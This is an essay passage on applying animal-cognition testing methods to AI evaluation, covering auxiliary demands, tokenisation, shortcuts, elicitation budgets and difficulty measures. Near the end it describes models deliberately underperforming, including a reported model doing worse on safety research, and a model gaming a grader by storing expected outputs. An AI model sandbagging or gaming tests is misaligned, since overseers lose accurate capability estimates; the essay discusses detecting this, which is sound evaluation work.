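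Researchers took decades to discover that the number of pecks mattered. The delay illustrates the main objection to Macphail's rule, which is that a defender can blame any failure on a condition nobody has tried yet. Macphail himself noted that there is no finite list of contextual variables, so nobody can rule them all out. Colombo and Scarf reply that some explanations are much more plausible than others. Few researchers would blame a failure on a difference in the size of the pictures, but equipment that keeps an animal from seeing them properly is a plausible cause. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, concedes that the hypothesis may be impossible to disprove, but values it for the research it has prompted.

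These replies justify using the null hypothesis as a working rule, but they don't make it likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* explains that a null hypothesis is privileged in statistics because of how statistical tests work. A theory about animal minds doesn't get this privilege just by being called "null". There is also evidence against Macphail's theory. *Arthropod Intelligence?*, a review about jumping spiders, cites studies in which monkeys, but not pigeons, learnt to sort pictures faster when a single feature decided the category. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (Bastos and Taylor, 2020) concludes from recent research on birds that intelligence varies across species.

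Colombo and Scarf accept part of this. They find no convincing difference in kind among the species they review, but think they differ in degree. A monkey transfers after one response to the sample and training with two pictures, whereas a pigeon needs 20 pecks and three pictures. They suggest that intelligence may lie mainly in how little the experimenter has to adjust the test before the animal shows what it can do. This fits our expectation that an intelligent animal is flexible, but Beck also had to adjust the test for his gibbons because of their fingers. Before using the amount of adjustment as a measure, we would have to separate adjustments for the body from adjustments for the mind.

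### Apes against children

In one of the largest direct comparisons of apes and people, Esther Herrmann, Josep Call and colleagues (2007) gave the 16 tasks in their Primate Cognition Test Battery to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two quantities. Others were social, such as copying a solution or using a person's gesture to find food. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children succeeded 74% of the time and the apes 33 to 36%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills that allow them to learn from their culture.

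David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins (2019) object that the children and apes in such studies differ in much more than species. The children have grown up with adults who constantly point at things, show them objects and demonstrate how to use them. The apes typically live in institutions and have far less experience of such interaction, and researchers test them under different conditions. If the apes do worse at interpreting a human gesture, the cause could be their species, their upbringing or the test.

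There is good evidence that upbringing affects how apes perform on tests. Jamie Russell and colleagues (2011) found that apes raised in a rich, human-like social environment did better than apes raised in ordinary captivity, especially on communication tasks, and scored much like two-and-a-half-year-old children. *Captive gibbons (Hylobatidae) use different referential cues in an object-choice task* describes a young gibbon, raised in close contact with people, that could find hidden food without training by following a person's pointing or glance. It was about as precise as great apes with a similar upbringing.

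An animal's history can also affect how well it solves physical problems. In one test, a peanut floats out of reach in a narrow tube, and a chimpanzee can raise it by spitting water into the tube. None of the chimpanzees tested at a German research centre solved it, but five of 24 at a facility in Africa did. *Chimpanzees’ (Pan troglodytes) problem-solving skills are influenced by housing facility* (2020) likewise found that success depended on where chimpanzees lived and how long they had been in captivity. A score from one site is therefore weak evidence about a whole species.

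The primatologist Christophe Boesch (2007) criticised comparisons of apes and children from the viewpoint of fieldwork. Wild chimpanzees range over many square kilometres, search for food and compete with their neighbours, while captive ones get regular meals in a small enclosure. Boesch doubted that comparing captive apes with children raised in normal homes could show what chimpanzees in general can do. His complaint is partly about *ecological validity*, which is whether a test resembles the conditions in which the behaviour matters. The same concern has shaped research on what chimpanzees know about what others can see.

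Tomasello and Call (2008), both members of Herrmann's team, replied that research needs both approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their view that "fieldwork is primary" because it shows what animals do. But very different mental processes can produce the same behaviour, and an observer in the field usually cannot change one condition at a time to work out which process is responsible. Testing captive apes can also reveal abilities that life in the wild never brings out, since they learn to point and use signs, which their wild relatives don't do.

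The battery's results also help to answer the critics. If unfamiliar people or a dull life had lowered the apes' scores overall, the chimpanzees should have trailed the children on the physical tasks too, and they did not. However, a lack of experience with people would hurt most on tasks that involve understanding people, which is where the apes fell behind. And if a particular upbringing can give apes new skills, upbringing could also account for some of the children's advantage. The comparison is good evidence of a gap between these children and these apes, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from being human and how much from being raised by humans.

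### Self-control in 36 species

Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two measures of self-control. In the first task, an experimenter hides food in the same place several times, then moves it to another while the animal watches. The animal must resist going back to the first place. In the second, the animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent cylinder, and the animal must still go around to the end instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. Species with larger brains scored higher on average, and absolute brain size predicted scores better than brain size relative to body size.

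Can Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) then gave the cylinder task to three species from the crow family not in the original sample. Ravens went to the open end in 100% of trials, jackdaws in 97% and New Caledonian crows in 92%. This put them level with great apes, whose brains are many times larger. Some researchers suggested that the number of neurons in certain brain regions predicted performance better than brain size did. But when Kabadayi and colleagues (2017) tested four species of parrot, which also have many neurons in those regions, the parrots did markedly worse than the crows and improved quickly with practice. The team concluded that either parrots have poor impulse control or the cylinder task is a poor measure of it.

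The hiding task had a different problem. Sarah Jelbert and colleagues (2016) noticed that most species other than primates did badly at it, and suspected that these animals had trouble following the experimenter's hands. They taught some New Caledonian crows to track food as a person moved it, and gave others unrelated training that required self-control. The birds that had learned to follow hands were more likely to pass the hiding task afterwards. So a crow may fail this test of self-control because it loses track of the food.

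These results weaken the link that MacLean and colleagues reported between brain size and self-control. Many of the largest-brained animals in their sample were primates, which are also best equipped to follow a human hand. Testing more species does not remove this bias if the test puts most of the added species at the same disadvantage.

### The human benchmark

Even a test that suits the animal's body and experience can be unfair if researchers judge the result against an unrealistic idea of how people would do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2013) uses the term *anthropofabulation* for treating humans as the standard while exaggerating their abilities. He complains that it "loads the deck against animal mentality" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). We imagine that people solve problems by careful reasoning, and then refuse to credit an animal with understanding because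 it relies on a rule of thumb, even though people often do the same.

In the trap-tube task, a monkey uses a stick to push food out of a transparent tube and has to avoid a hole in the middle, into which the food could fall. One capuchin monkey trained by Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli (1994) learnt to do this. When they turned the tube over so that the hole was at the top and harmless, the monkey went on avoiding it. Researchers took such behaviour as a sign that the animal was following a rule without understanding why it worked. Francisco Silva and colleagues (2005) later gave similar problems to adult humans, who also tended to avoid the harmless trap. We wouldn't conclude that the adults failed to understand holes, because they may have seen no reason to change a harmless habit. Experimenters who use human performance as a standard should therefore measure it on the same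 test.

Juliane Bräuer and colleagues (2020) raise a deeper objection, that there is "not one cognition" (summarised in the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *More Than One Cognition*). Researchers tend to assume that the mental skills that occur together in people also occur together in animals, so a species that is good at one should be good at the others. Chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows contradict this, because each is highly sophisticated in one area but poor in others that psychologists expected to go with it. Bräuer and colleagues propose studying the skills that matter in each species' own life, including those at which animals beat people, such as navigation, recognising patterns and waiting for a larger reward.

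This argument is hard to reconcile with the fairly consistent rankings in the project that Duke Health described. The rankings may be consistent because the project compared only primates, which are close relatives with similar senses and hands. Chimpanzees, dogs and crows have much less in common. There is also little evidence on more distant species because, as Varnon and Moore point out, researchers concentrate on rodents and primates and seldom look beyond mammals and birds. Even if no single ranking fits all animals, we can compare them on one skill at a time, provided the test measures the same skill in each.

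### Identical tests or adapted ones

Designing a test that measures the same skill in every species is hard. An identical test will suit some species' bodies and habits better than others, but adapting it to each species may turn it into several different tests. Alessandroni, Altschul and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and promises of big team comparative cognition*, discuss this problem from their experience with ManyManys, a collaboration of many laboratories that compares widely different species. They recommend *species-fair* tests, which keep the core of the task the same but change the procedure to suit each species' senses, body and motivation. A memory test might use smells for one species and pictures for another. A 15-minute wait between trials may be fine for a fish in an aquarium but unsuitable for a monkey in a testing box. Pictures can reward a human infant, whereas other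 animals may need food or the company of their own kind.

Alessandroni and colleagues describe a two-step method that some researchers recommend. Researchers first compare species under conditions that are as identical as possible, which gives a baseline. They then test them again with versions of the test adapted to each species.

An experiment with fish and primates shows why both steps are useful. Lucie Salwiczek and colleagues (2012) offered animals food on two plates and removed one of them if the animal ate from the other first. The animal could eat from both only by starting with the plate that would otherwise be removed. Cleaner fish face a similar choice on the reef, where some of the fish they clean will swim away if made to wait. Adult cleaner fish learnt the rule, while most of the capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and orangutans did not. Laurent Prétôt and colleagues (2016) later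 changed how they presented the options, and the monkeys did better. Researchers with only the first result would have ranked a small fish above apes, while the second result alone would not have shown that the fish needed less help with a problem that resembles its daily life.

Adapting a test also gives researchers more ways to get the answer they want. If they adjust it until a favourite species passes but don't make the same effort for others, the comparison is biased towards the favourite. An adjustment may also introduce a clue like the one Hans used. Alessandroni and colleagues warn that researchers competing to publish on "clever" animals sometimes change the definition of an ability so that their species qualifies. ManyManys tries to prevent this by having specialists in different species agree on definitions and designs. Alessandroni and colleagues also recommend that each site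 record exactly how it ran the test.

Researchers can learn more by looking at how an animal succeeds and fails, including its errors and reaction times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "signature testing", as opposed to "success testing". Colombo and Scarf give the example of monkeys and pigeons that were taught to press five pictures in a fixed order, A to E, and then shown only two at a time. Monkeys took longer to press the second picture when the pair skipped part of the list, as if they were running through the missing items. For example, they pressed D more slowly after B than after C. Pigeons showed no such delay, and they did poorly on pairs from the middle of the list.

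The pigeons knew more than this test had shown. When the experimenters added a single middle pair, B and C, to sessions of the familiar full list, all four pigeons they tested performed very well within 16 trials. In the earlier test, the sudden switch to a session made up entirely of pairs had probably confused them. These later results show that pigeons know which picture comes first, but a high score doesn't show whether they run through the list as monkeys seem to do.

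## Giving AI systems a fair test

An AI system can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, point out that psychologists who test people guard against both undeserved passes, as when a student cheats, and undeserved failures, as when a student knows the material but fails because of nerves. Researchers who test language models worry much more about undeserved passes than about undeserved failures.

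In some ways machines are easier to test than animals. An evaluator can run the same system thousands of times from the same starting point, and it never gets tired or full. This makes it feasible to try all 729 combinations of conditions in Bitterman's example, which would be hopeless with rats. But a language model's training data may include the test and its answers, a problem that doesn't arise with animals.

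### Two biases

Millière and Rathkopf call the first bias *auxiliary oversight*, the assumption that a system that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. The system may instead have failed because of an auxiliary demand, which is a requirement of the test that lowers the system's performance but is conceptually separate from that ability.

Obstacles can also lie in how the system computes its answer. A model that has to answer immediately may fail a problem that it solves when it can write out intermediate steps. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can repeat its internal calculation many times before answering. In one problem, somebody who put glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions the model rated "jars" as more likely, and after more it rated the correct answer, "glow sticks", as more likely. Memorised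 answers can also interfere with a method the model has learned. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2022) found that a network could develop a general method for a kind of addition and still do badly on new sums because of this interference.

The other bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is the refusal to credit a system with an ability because it doesn't do the task as people do. Millière and Rathkopf would say that a model can add if it uses an unfamiliar method that works for any numbers, but not if it relies on a giant table of memorised sums, because it would fail on a sum missing from the table. They consider human abilities a reasonable place to start looking, but argue that a system should not have to resemble people to pass, even though people are our only undisputed example of thinking in language.

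It can be hard to decide whether a demand is auxiliary. Taylor Webb and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the test with a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as before, but GPT models did much worse, which suggested that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which language models did poorly without a programming tool. People must keep count too, but they can look back at the list. An evaluator can test this explanation by giving the models the tool and checking whether the gap shrinks.

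### Matching the conditions

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that anyone who infers a deep difference between people and machines from a machine's odd mistakes should first check whether both faced the same constraints. His examples from image recognition match the constraints in three ways.

One way to compare AI systems fairly with people is to give the systems a human limitation. Researchers had found that changing an image too slightly for people to notice could make a network classify a cat as a dog. But people see an image through a screen and their eyes, both of which lose detail. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool networks when the image first passed through a model of the retina. These changes made the cat look more like a dog, and people who saw the image briefly also tended to call it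 a dog.

Alternatively, researchers can test people under a machine's limitations. Image-recognition networks confidently labelled some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they could not answer "black and white bars". When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels too, they picked the same labels as the networks more often than expected by chance.

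A fair comparison sometimes requires different test materials for people and AI systems. Shimon Ullman and colleagues found that people's accuracy at recognising cropped pictures drops suddenly when the crop shrinks to a critical size, whereas networks' accuracy falls gradually. But the crops came from experiments on people. When Christina Funke and colleagues used crops selected for a network, its accuracy dropped suddenly too.

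Fair conditions can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone considers this failure much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak.

Andrew Lampinen (2023) applied the same reasoning to language models, in a study that Millière and Rathkopf recount. In earlier work, people had outperformed models at matching verbs to distant subjects. The test sentences were like "the keys that the man by the doors holds *are* rusty", but with more deeply nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as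 well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

### Demands that weigh most on weaker models

Auxiliary demands do not affect all systems equally. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 openly available models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They measured each ability with a more demanding and a less demanding method.

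To test grammar, Hu and Frank asked the model which of two sentences was better English. In a less demanding version, they compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences, so it didn't have to understand a question about grammar. They tested the prediction of a missing word similarly. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50.

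Models generally did better on the less demanding tests, and the advantage tended to be larger for smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant in three of the four areas, but not for puzzles like the one about the coat. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training, on number analogies and word prediction. In both, the model showed the ability earlier on the less demanding test.

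Forecasts of AI progress can be wrong when models get better at meeting a test's auxiliary demands, because the higher scores can look like growth in the ability being tested. Suppose three generations of a model are able to solve 60%, 70% and 80% of the problems in a test, but handle its answer format correctly 50%, 80% and 100% of the time. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the scores will be 30%, 56% and 80%. Someone who treated these scores as measures of ability would underestimate the first model and expect gains of about 25 points per generation, when the underlying ability is improving by 10.

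Later models show a similar pattern on harder material. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models fill gaps in proofs written in a simple formal language. Weaker models such as GPT-4o mostly made syntax errors, so they failed before anyone could judge their reasoning. The strongest models mostly made logical or structural errors. A single percentage would therefore mainly measure skill with notation for the weaker models and reasoning for the strongest.

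### Number tokenisation as a handicap

Voudouris and colleagues compare testing language models on arithmetic to the test that misled researchers about dogs. Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into chunks called tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received long numbers in chunks of three digits, starting from the left. The number 8302080 became 830, 208 and 0, while the answer to 8302080 + 3529456 became 118, 315 and 36. The chunks of the answer therefore didn't line up with those of the numbers being added.

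Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, fixed this by adding commas, which made the chunks start from the right. Accuracy on sums with seven to nine digits rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, which suggests that the models did not improve just because they were more used to numbers with commas. Adding tokens without realigning the digits did not help, so extra time to compute probably does not explain the improvement either.

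When numbers were written without commas and their sum had more digits than either of them, GPT-3.5 added them correctly only 8% of the time. In nearly all its wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. Extra carries make a sum harder for people but had no clear effect on the model, so an evaluator who graded these sums by human difficulty would have missed what made them hard for GPT-3.5.

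These results no longer hold for simple sums. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four open models, three of which used multi-digit tokens, scored 98.5% to 100% on simple addition. But the handicap remains. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that recent open GPT and Llama models still group up to three digits into one token, and *AI-rithmetic* (2026), which covers frontier reasoning models, found that misaligned tokens still cause errors in GPT models on longer sums.

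Unlike a sensory handicap, tokenisation need not destroy information. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that a model could learn how many times each letter occurs in each token and add up the counts. Singh and Strouse's models could rewrite numbers with commas and then add the numbers almost as accurately as when the commas were already there. Much like a person doing sums in Roman numerals, the models had the information they needed, but in an inconvenient form.

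Evaluators can also be too quick to blame tokenisation for odd failures. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) found two small models that always counted a row of repeated items correctly when commas separated the items, but never when spaces did. The spaced rows were exactly ten tokens long, so merged tokens could not explain the failure. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), models counted random strings more accurately than simpler items, although each string took about four times as many tokens. An evaluator who suspects a handicap has to remove it and see whether performance improves, as Beck did when he raised the gibbons' strings.

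### Five principles and a test of transitive inference

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, propose five principles:

1. Design control conditions as if trying to prove your own explanation wrong.
2. Check that the result holds when the materials change.
3. Study the kinds of failure, as well as how many there are.
4. Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about the mechanism behind it.
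5. Meet the system where it is, and note its limitations.

The fourth includes a useful naming convention. Adult meerkats give pups injured prey to practise on, and do so less as the pups grow. Biologists call this "functional teaching", a term that doesn't assume the adults know what the pups have yet to learn. Rane and colleagues suggest similar labels for AI, such as saying that a model has "functional theory of mind" if it passes tests about other people's beliefs.

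They applied the principles by testing GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on transitive inference. This means concluding that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. Researchers have tested this ability in animals from rats to wasps. In the first experiment, the prompt ranked seven items by comparing the six neighbouring pairs, and the model had to compare every possible pair. Some lists ranked animals correctly by size, some ranked them in reverse, and others used random strings. The prompts used either "bigger" or ">".

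The second experiment resembled a test used with pigeons. The researchers picked seven words with no natural order, labelled here A to G, and showed GPT-4o two neighbouring words at a time. The model chose one, and the researchers told it whether the choice was correct. A was always correct over B, B over C, and so on, with ten trials for each of the six pairs. The model then had to choose between words that had not been paired before, such as B and F.

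| What GPT-4o had to order | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Letters in short puzzles | 100% |
| Animals ranked correctly by size | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals ranked in reverse | 78% |
| Words learned through trial and feedback | 40% |

In the last test, the model did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, so it showed no sign of transitive inference, even though it had learned the neighbouring pairs within three to five trials. Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a general ability to make such inferences. The results show that its success depended heavily on presentation, but they do not establish this broader conclusion. The tests may have imposed auxiliary demands, since the reversed list required the model to ignore what it knew about the sizes of animals, and the feedback test required it to guess that the pairs formed an order.

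Later models do much better at ordering, given time to reason. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the two people at the ends of the line. On lines of 4 to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 was right 77.1% of the time with reasoning switched off and 99.9% at high effort. Jiang and Zhai also reworded the problems without changing the answers, for example to "Bob is behind Amy". With 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort was right 94% of the time on the original wording but only 65% on the reworded version. So its ordering ability is real over a wide range of line lengths, but still depends on wording at the edge of that range.

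### Passing for the wrong reason

Even GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores don't show that it can follow a chain of a thousand comparisons. The person at the front of the line appears in only one statement, which says that somebody is behind them. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that finding this statement is enough to answer the question. Asking about two people in the middle of the line would prevent this shortcut, and Rane and colleagues took this precaution in their feedback test.

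Clues of this kind are common. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) found that simple features could predict the answers to benchmark questions. Chung and colleagues (2025, cited by Jiang and Zhai) reported that GPT-3.5 scored higher on two tests of logic when prompted to avoid logical reasoning. An evaluator can remove the suspected clue and leave the problem intact, as Pfungst did when he hid the questioner from Clever Hans. If performance falls sharply, the system was relying on the clue. If the clue is unknown, the evaluator can instead remove the information needed to solve the problem and leave everything else in place. If the system still does better than chance, it is using something other than that information.

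A model may have memorised the answers to published problems, so a fair test needs new ones. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) used invented names so that models could not answer from facts they already knew. A program can also generate new problems of the same kind for each test, although a model may still have learned patterns common to that program's problems. A much lower score on new problems than on published ones of equal difficulty suggests that the model answered many of the published ones from memory.

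An unintended rule is hard to spot because it can produce correct answers. In the visual puzzles that Mitchell's group gave to AI models, digits stood for colours and were supposed to be arbitrary. Mitchell reports that one model, Gemini, based a rule on the digits' numerical properties. Assigning different digits to the same colours would expose a rule like this.

Systems can also exploit the grader. Suppose a program counts as correct if it gives the right output for three test inputs. A model that can see the tests could write a program that only stores the three outputs. A second, hidden set of tests would catch this, and so would a person reading a sample of the successful attempts. Graders can also be wrong without being exploited. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a flaw in the scoring software produced an apparent effect of 29.8 percentage points, which disappeared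 when the researchers fixed the flaw. Evaluators can check a grader beforehand by giving it blank answers, wrong answers and correct answers in unusual formats.

### A test procedure

An evaluator could combine these precautions as follows:

1. State the ability to be tested, and list everything else the test requires.
2. Set a budget before testing. It should cover computing per task, staff time for improving prompts and tools, and any extra training of the model.
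3. Vary the format, including the wording, the order of the information and the form of the answer, while keeping the correct answer the same.
4. Vary the instructions and worked examples, and offer tools for any demand that is not part of the ability.
5. Vary the computing allowance, and record how much the system actually used.
6. Choose the best combination on one set of tasks, then measure it on another.
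7. Run the controls for memorised answers, clues and faults in the grader.
8. Report the best result that survives the controls, the budget behind it, and the result at ordinary settings.

The answer format can reverse a finding, and no single format is fair for every ability. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* first found that extra training lowered models' scores on common-sense questions by 3 points. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions but allowed only a letter as the answer, the training raised scores by 1.7 points. The letter-only format was unsuitable for logic problems, where it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

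A fair test also needs care over how much computing each system uses. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a well-known set of abstract puzzles at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per task, according to Mitchell, so the score is hard to interpret without the cost. Changing a setting doesn't guarantee that a system does more computing. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) excluded some models from a comparison of reasoning on and off because they used no reasoning tokens even when it was on. Extra computing also doesn't remove every handicap. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 at two high levels of reasoning effort and found that it still did worse in Italian, Japanese and Turkish than in English, by 7.8 points on average.

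The separate set of tasks in step 6 keeps the evaluator from mistaking luck for capability. Suppose 20 combinations of prompts and tools each have a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tries each on 100 tasks. If the results vary independently, the best combination will score about 59% by chance. On new tasks, the same combination should score about 50%.

### Why a danger forecast needs an upper estimate

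A company choosing between two AI assistants wants to know how well each will work in its own office. If one does well only with elaborate prompts that the staff will never write, its low score at ordinary settings is the right score for this choice.

A forecast of dangerous capabilities has to cover what anybody could get the system to do, including a skilled person with good tools and plenty of money. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a system can complete half of a set of dangerous tasks. The system completes 20% at ordinary settings and 60% with the best prompts and tools. The 20% figure accurately describes everyday use, but a developer who relied on it would not add safeguards that the system already needs. Underestimating the system is also a worse error than overestimating it, because it may allow serious harm, while overestimating may lead only to unnecessary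 precautions.

Even the best measured result is only a lower limit on capability, because somebody else may find a better method. A forecaster should leave a wider margin above that result when performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, since this suggests the true figure could be higher still. On the original wording with 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 scored 67% without reasoning, 85% at medium effort and 94% at high effort, so a larger budget might well have raised its score further. On the reworded problems, going from medium to high effort added only 3.5 points, so a larger budget would probably have helped less.

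The forecaster also has to keep the testing effort comparable across systems. If evaluators spend a day on prompts for an old model and a month on prompts for a new one, some of the apparent progress will come from the extra work on prompts.

### Systems that may not be trying

A lack of motivation can also hide an ability. In the mirror test, researchers put a mark on an animal's body and see whether it uses a mirror to find and remove it. Millière and Rathkopf note that an animal may recognise itself but fail because it doesn't care about the mark. AI scores can show a similar effect. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research.

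Evaluators can borrow Bitterman's approach by varying the conditions that might affect a model's effort. For example, they can present the same task as an exam, as paid work, or as research for different purposes, and compare the scores. A large difference means the lower score understates the model's capability. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a model that held back under every description would score the same as one that lacked the ability. Training the model briefly on similar tasks and rewarding success may bring out a hidden ability, but it may also teach a new one. This ambiguity matters less for an upper estimate of capability, because someone who wanted to misuse the model could train it too.

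### When a failure counts

Critics objected that Macphail's null hypothesis could not be disproved. All this adjustment invites the same objection, because an evaluator can always blame a system's failure on the wrong prompt or too little computing power. Enough help can also make almost any system pass. If the prompt contains the solution, for example, a system can pass a reasoning test by copying it.

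Stating the budget answers the first complaint by narrowing the claim. It is nearly impossible to establish that a system cannot do a task, but others can check a claim that it failed with certain tools, $500 of computing per attempt and two weeks of expert work on the prompts. A sceptic who thinks more effort would succeed can test that. The budget should reflect the purpose of the test. For a forecast about misuse by small criminal groups, it should be at least as large as such a group could afford, because a failure at $500 is poor evidence about somebody who can spend $50,000.

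The evaluator can avoid giving too much help by applying Millière and Rathkopf's condition that an auxiliary demand must be separate from the ability being tested. A calculator is therefore fair in a test of scientific reasoning but not in a test of arithmetic. In doubtful cases, the evaluator can give the same help to a much weaker system. If that system also passes, the help probably explains the success. A system that keeps failing despite fair help and a generous budget, with no sign of holding back, is in much the same position as Nim, whose teachers found no grammar even after removing the obvious obstacle.

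## Computing difficulty from the task itself

A fair test shows more reliably which tasks a system can do, but an evaluator still has to know how hard those tasks are. One option is to calculate difficulty from the task alone. This would require no human timings and could rate tasks that neither people nor machines can yet do.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) give another reason to want an absolute score. An IQ score compares a person with a population. A relative score for machines would keep shifting, because the population of machines changes with every advance in technology and some machines may be many orders of magnitude better than others.

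### Program length and running time

Most attempts start from *Kolmogorov complexity*, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is the output, p is a program written in bits, and U(p) is what that program prints on a fixed computer U, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print zeros in a loop. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a trillion bits, because no program much shorter than the full list can print it.

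K ignores how long the program takes to run. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a variant that adds the logarithm of the running time:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) }

The logarithm comes from the effort of searching for the program. Levin's search method runs all possible programs side by side and halves a program's share of the computing time for each extra bit of length. It finds program p within roughly 2^length(p) × time(p) steps. The logarithm of that number is the sum above, so each additional bit of Kt doubles the number of steps. For example, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a Kt of 20 + 10 = 30 bits, and the search finds it within about a billion steps.

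### The C-test

In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used Levin's measure to build the C-test, which resembles the letter series in IQ tests. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) lists the series a, d, g, j with a difficulty of 9; the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a difficulty of 12. It alternates between a series that runs backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and one that skips every other letter (a, c, e), so the next letter is g.

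A generator produces each letter series by running short programs in a minimal language. It keeps a series only if all programs of about the same length that reproduce the visible letters also produce the same next letter. The series a, b, b, c, c fails this check because "write the nth letter n times" gives another c, while "write a once and every later letter twice" gives d, and neither rule is clearly simpler.

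In preliminary experiments, people did worse as the calculated difficulty rose, and their scores correlated with their IQ results. This is evidence for the approach, because the difficulty was calculated without using any human results. But letter series are a narrow kind of problem. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recall in *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) that Dowe and a colleague wrote a very small program in 2003 that scored fairly well on many IQ tests. Skill at such puzzles is therefore weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) reports the further criticism that the C-test is static, since a letter series doesn't react to the test-taker.

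### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's definition covers tasks that do react. An *agent* takes actions, and an *environment* responds with observations and rewards. The agent's universal intelligence is its expected total reward in every computable environment, weighted by the simplicity of the environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ, and V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ, which lies between 0 and 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any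 environment.

K(μ) measures the complexity of an environment, which can differ greatly from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with intricate rules that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It is very complex, but an agent can succeed in it by doing nothing. They suggest that a problem is hard if its simplest good solution is complex.

Researchers later built a prototype of a test along these lines and gave the same exercises to people and simple learning algorithms, with a suitable interface for each. People did not clearly outperform the algorithms. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly, and suggest that its patterns may have been too simple and its range of environments too limited. They are probably right, but they rejected a supposedly universal measure partly because it failed to rank people above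 simple programs. Human performance therefore helped decide whether the test was judged valid, even though it had no part in the formula.

### The effort of finding a solution

Hernández-Orallo turned the remark about simple solutions into a definition. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a task's difficulty is the length of the shortest policy that does well enough:

difficulty(μ) = min { length(π) : expected result of π on μ ≥ 1 − ε }

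The tolerance ε is how far a policy's result may fall below perfect and still be acceptable. Without it, difficulty would depend on the complexity of a flawless policy, even if a much simpler one did nearly as well. This measure correctly assigns a difficulty near zero to the intricate environment that always gives a reward.

Under this definition, no policy can do acceptably on a task whose difficulty exceeds the policy's own length, since the policy would then itself be a shorter solution. This limit does not constrain modern AI systems in practice. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters is a policy 16 billion bits long, and no realistic task comes close to that difficulty.

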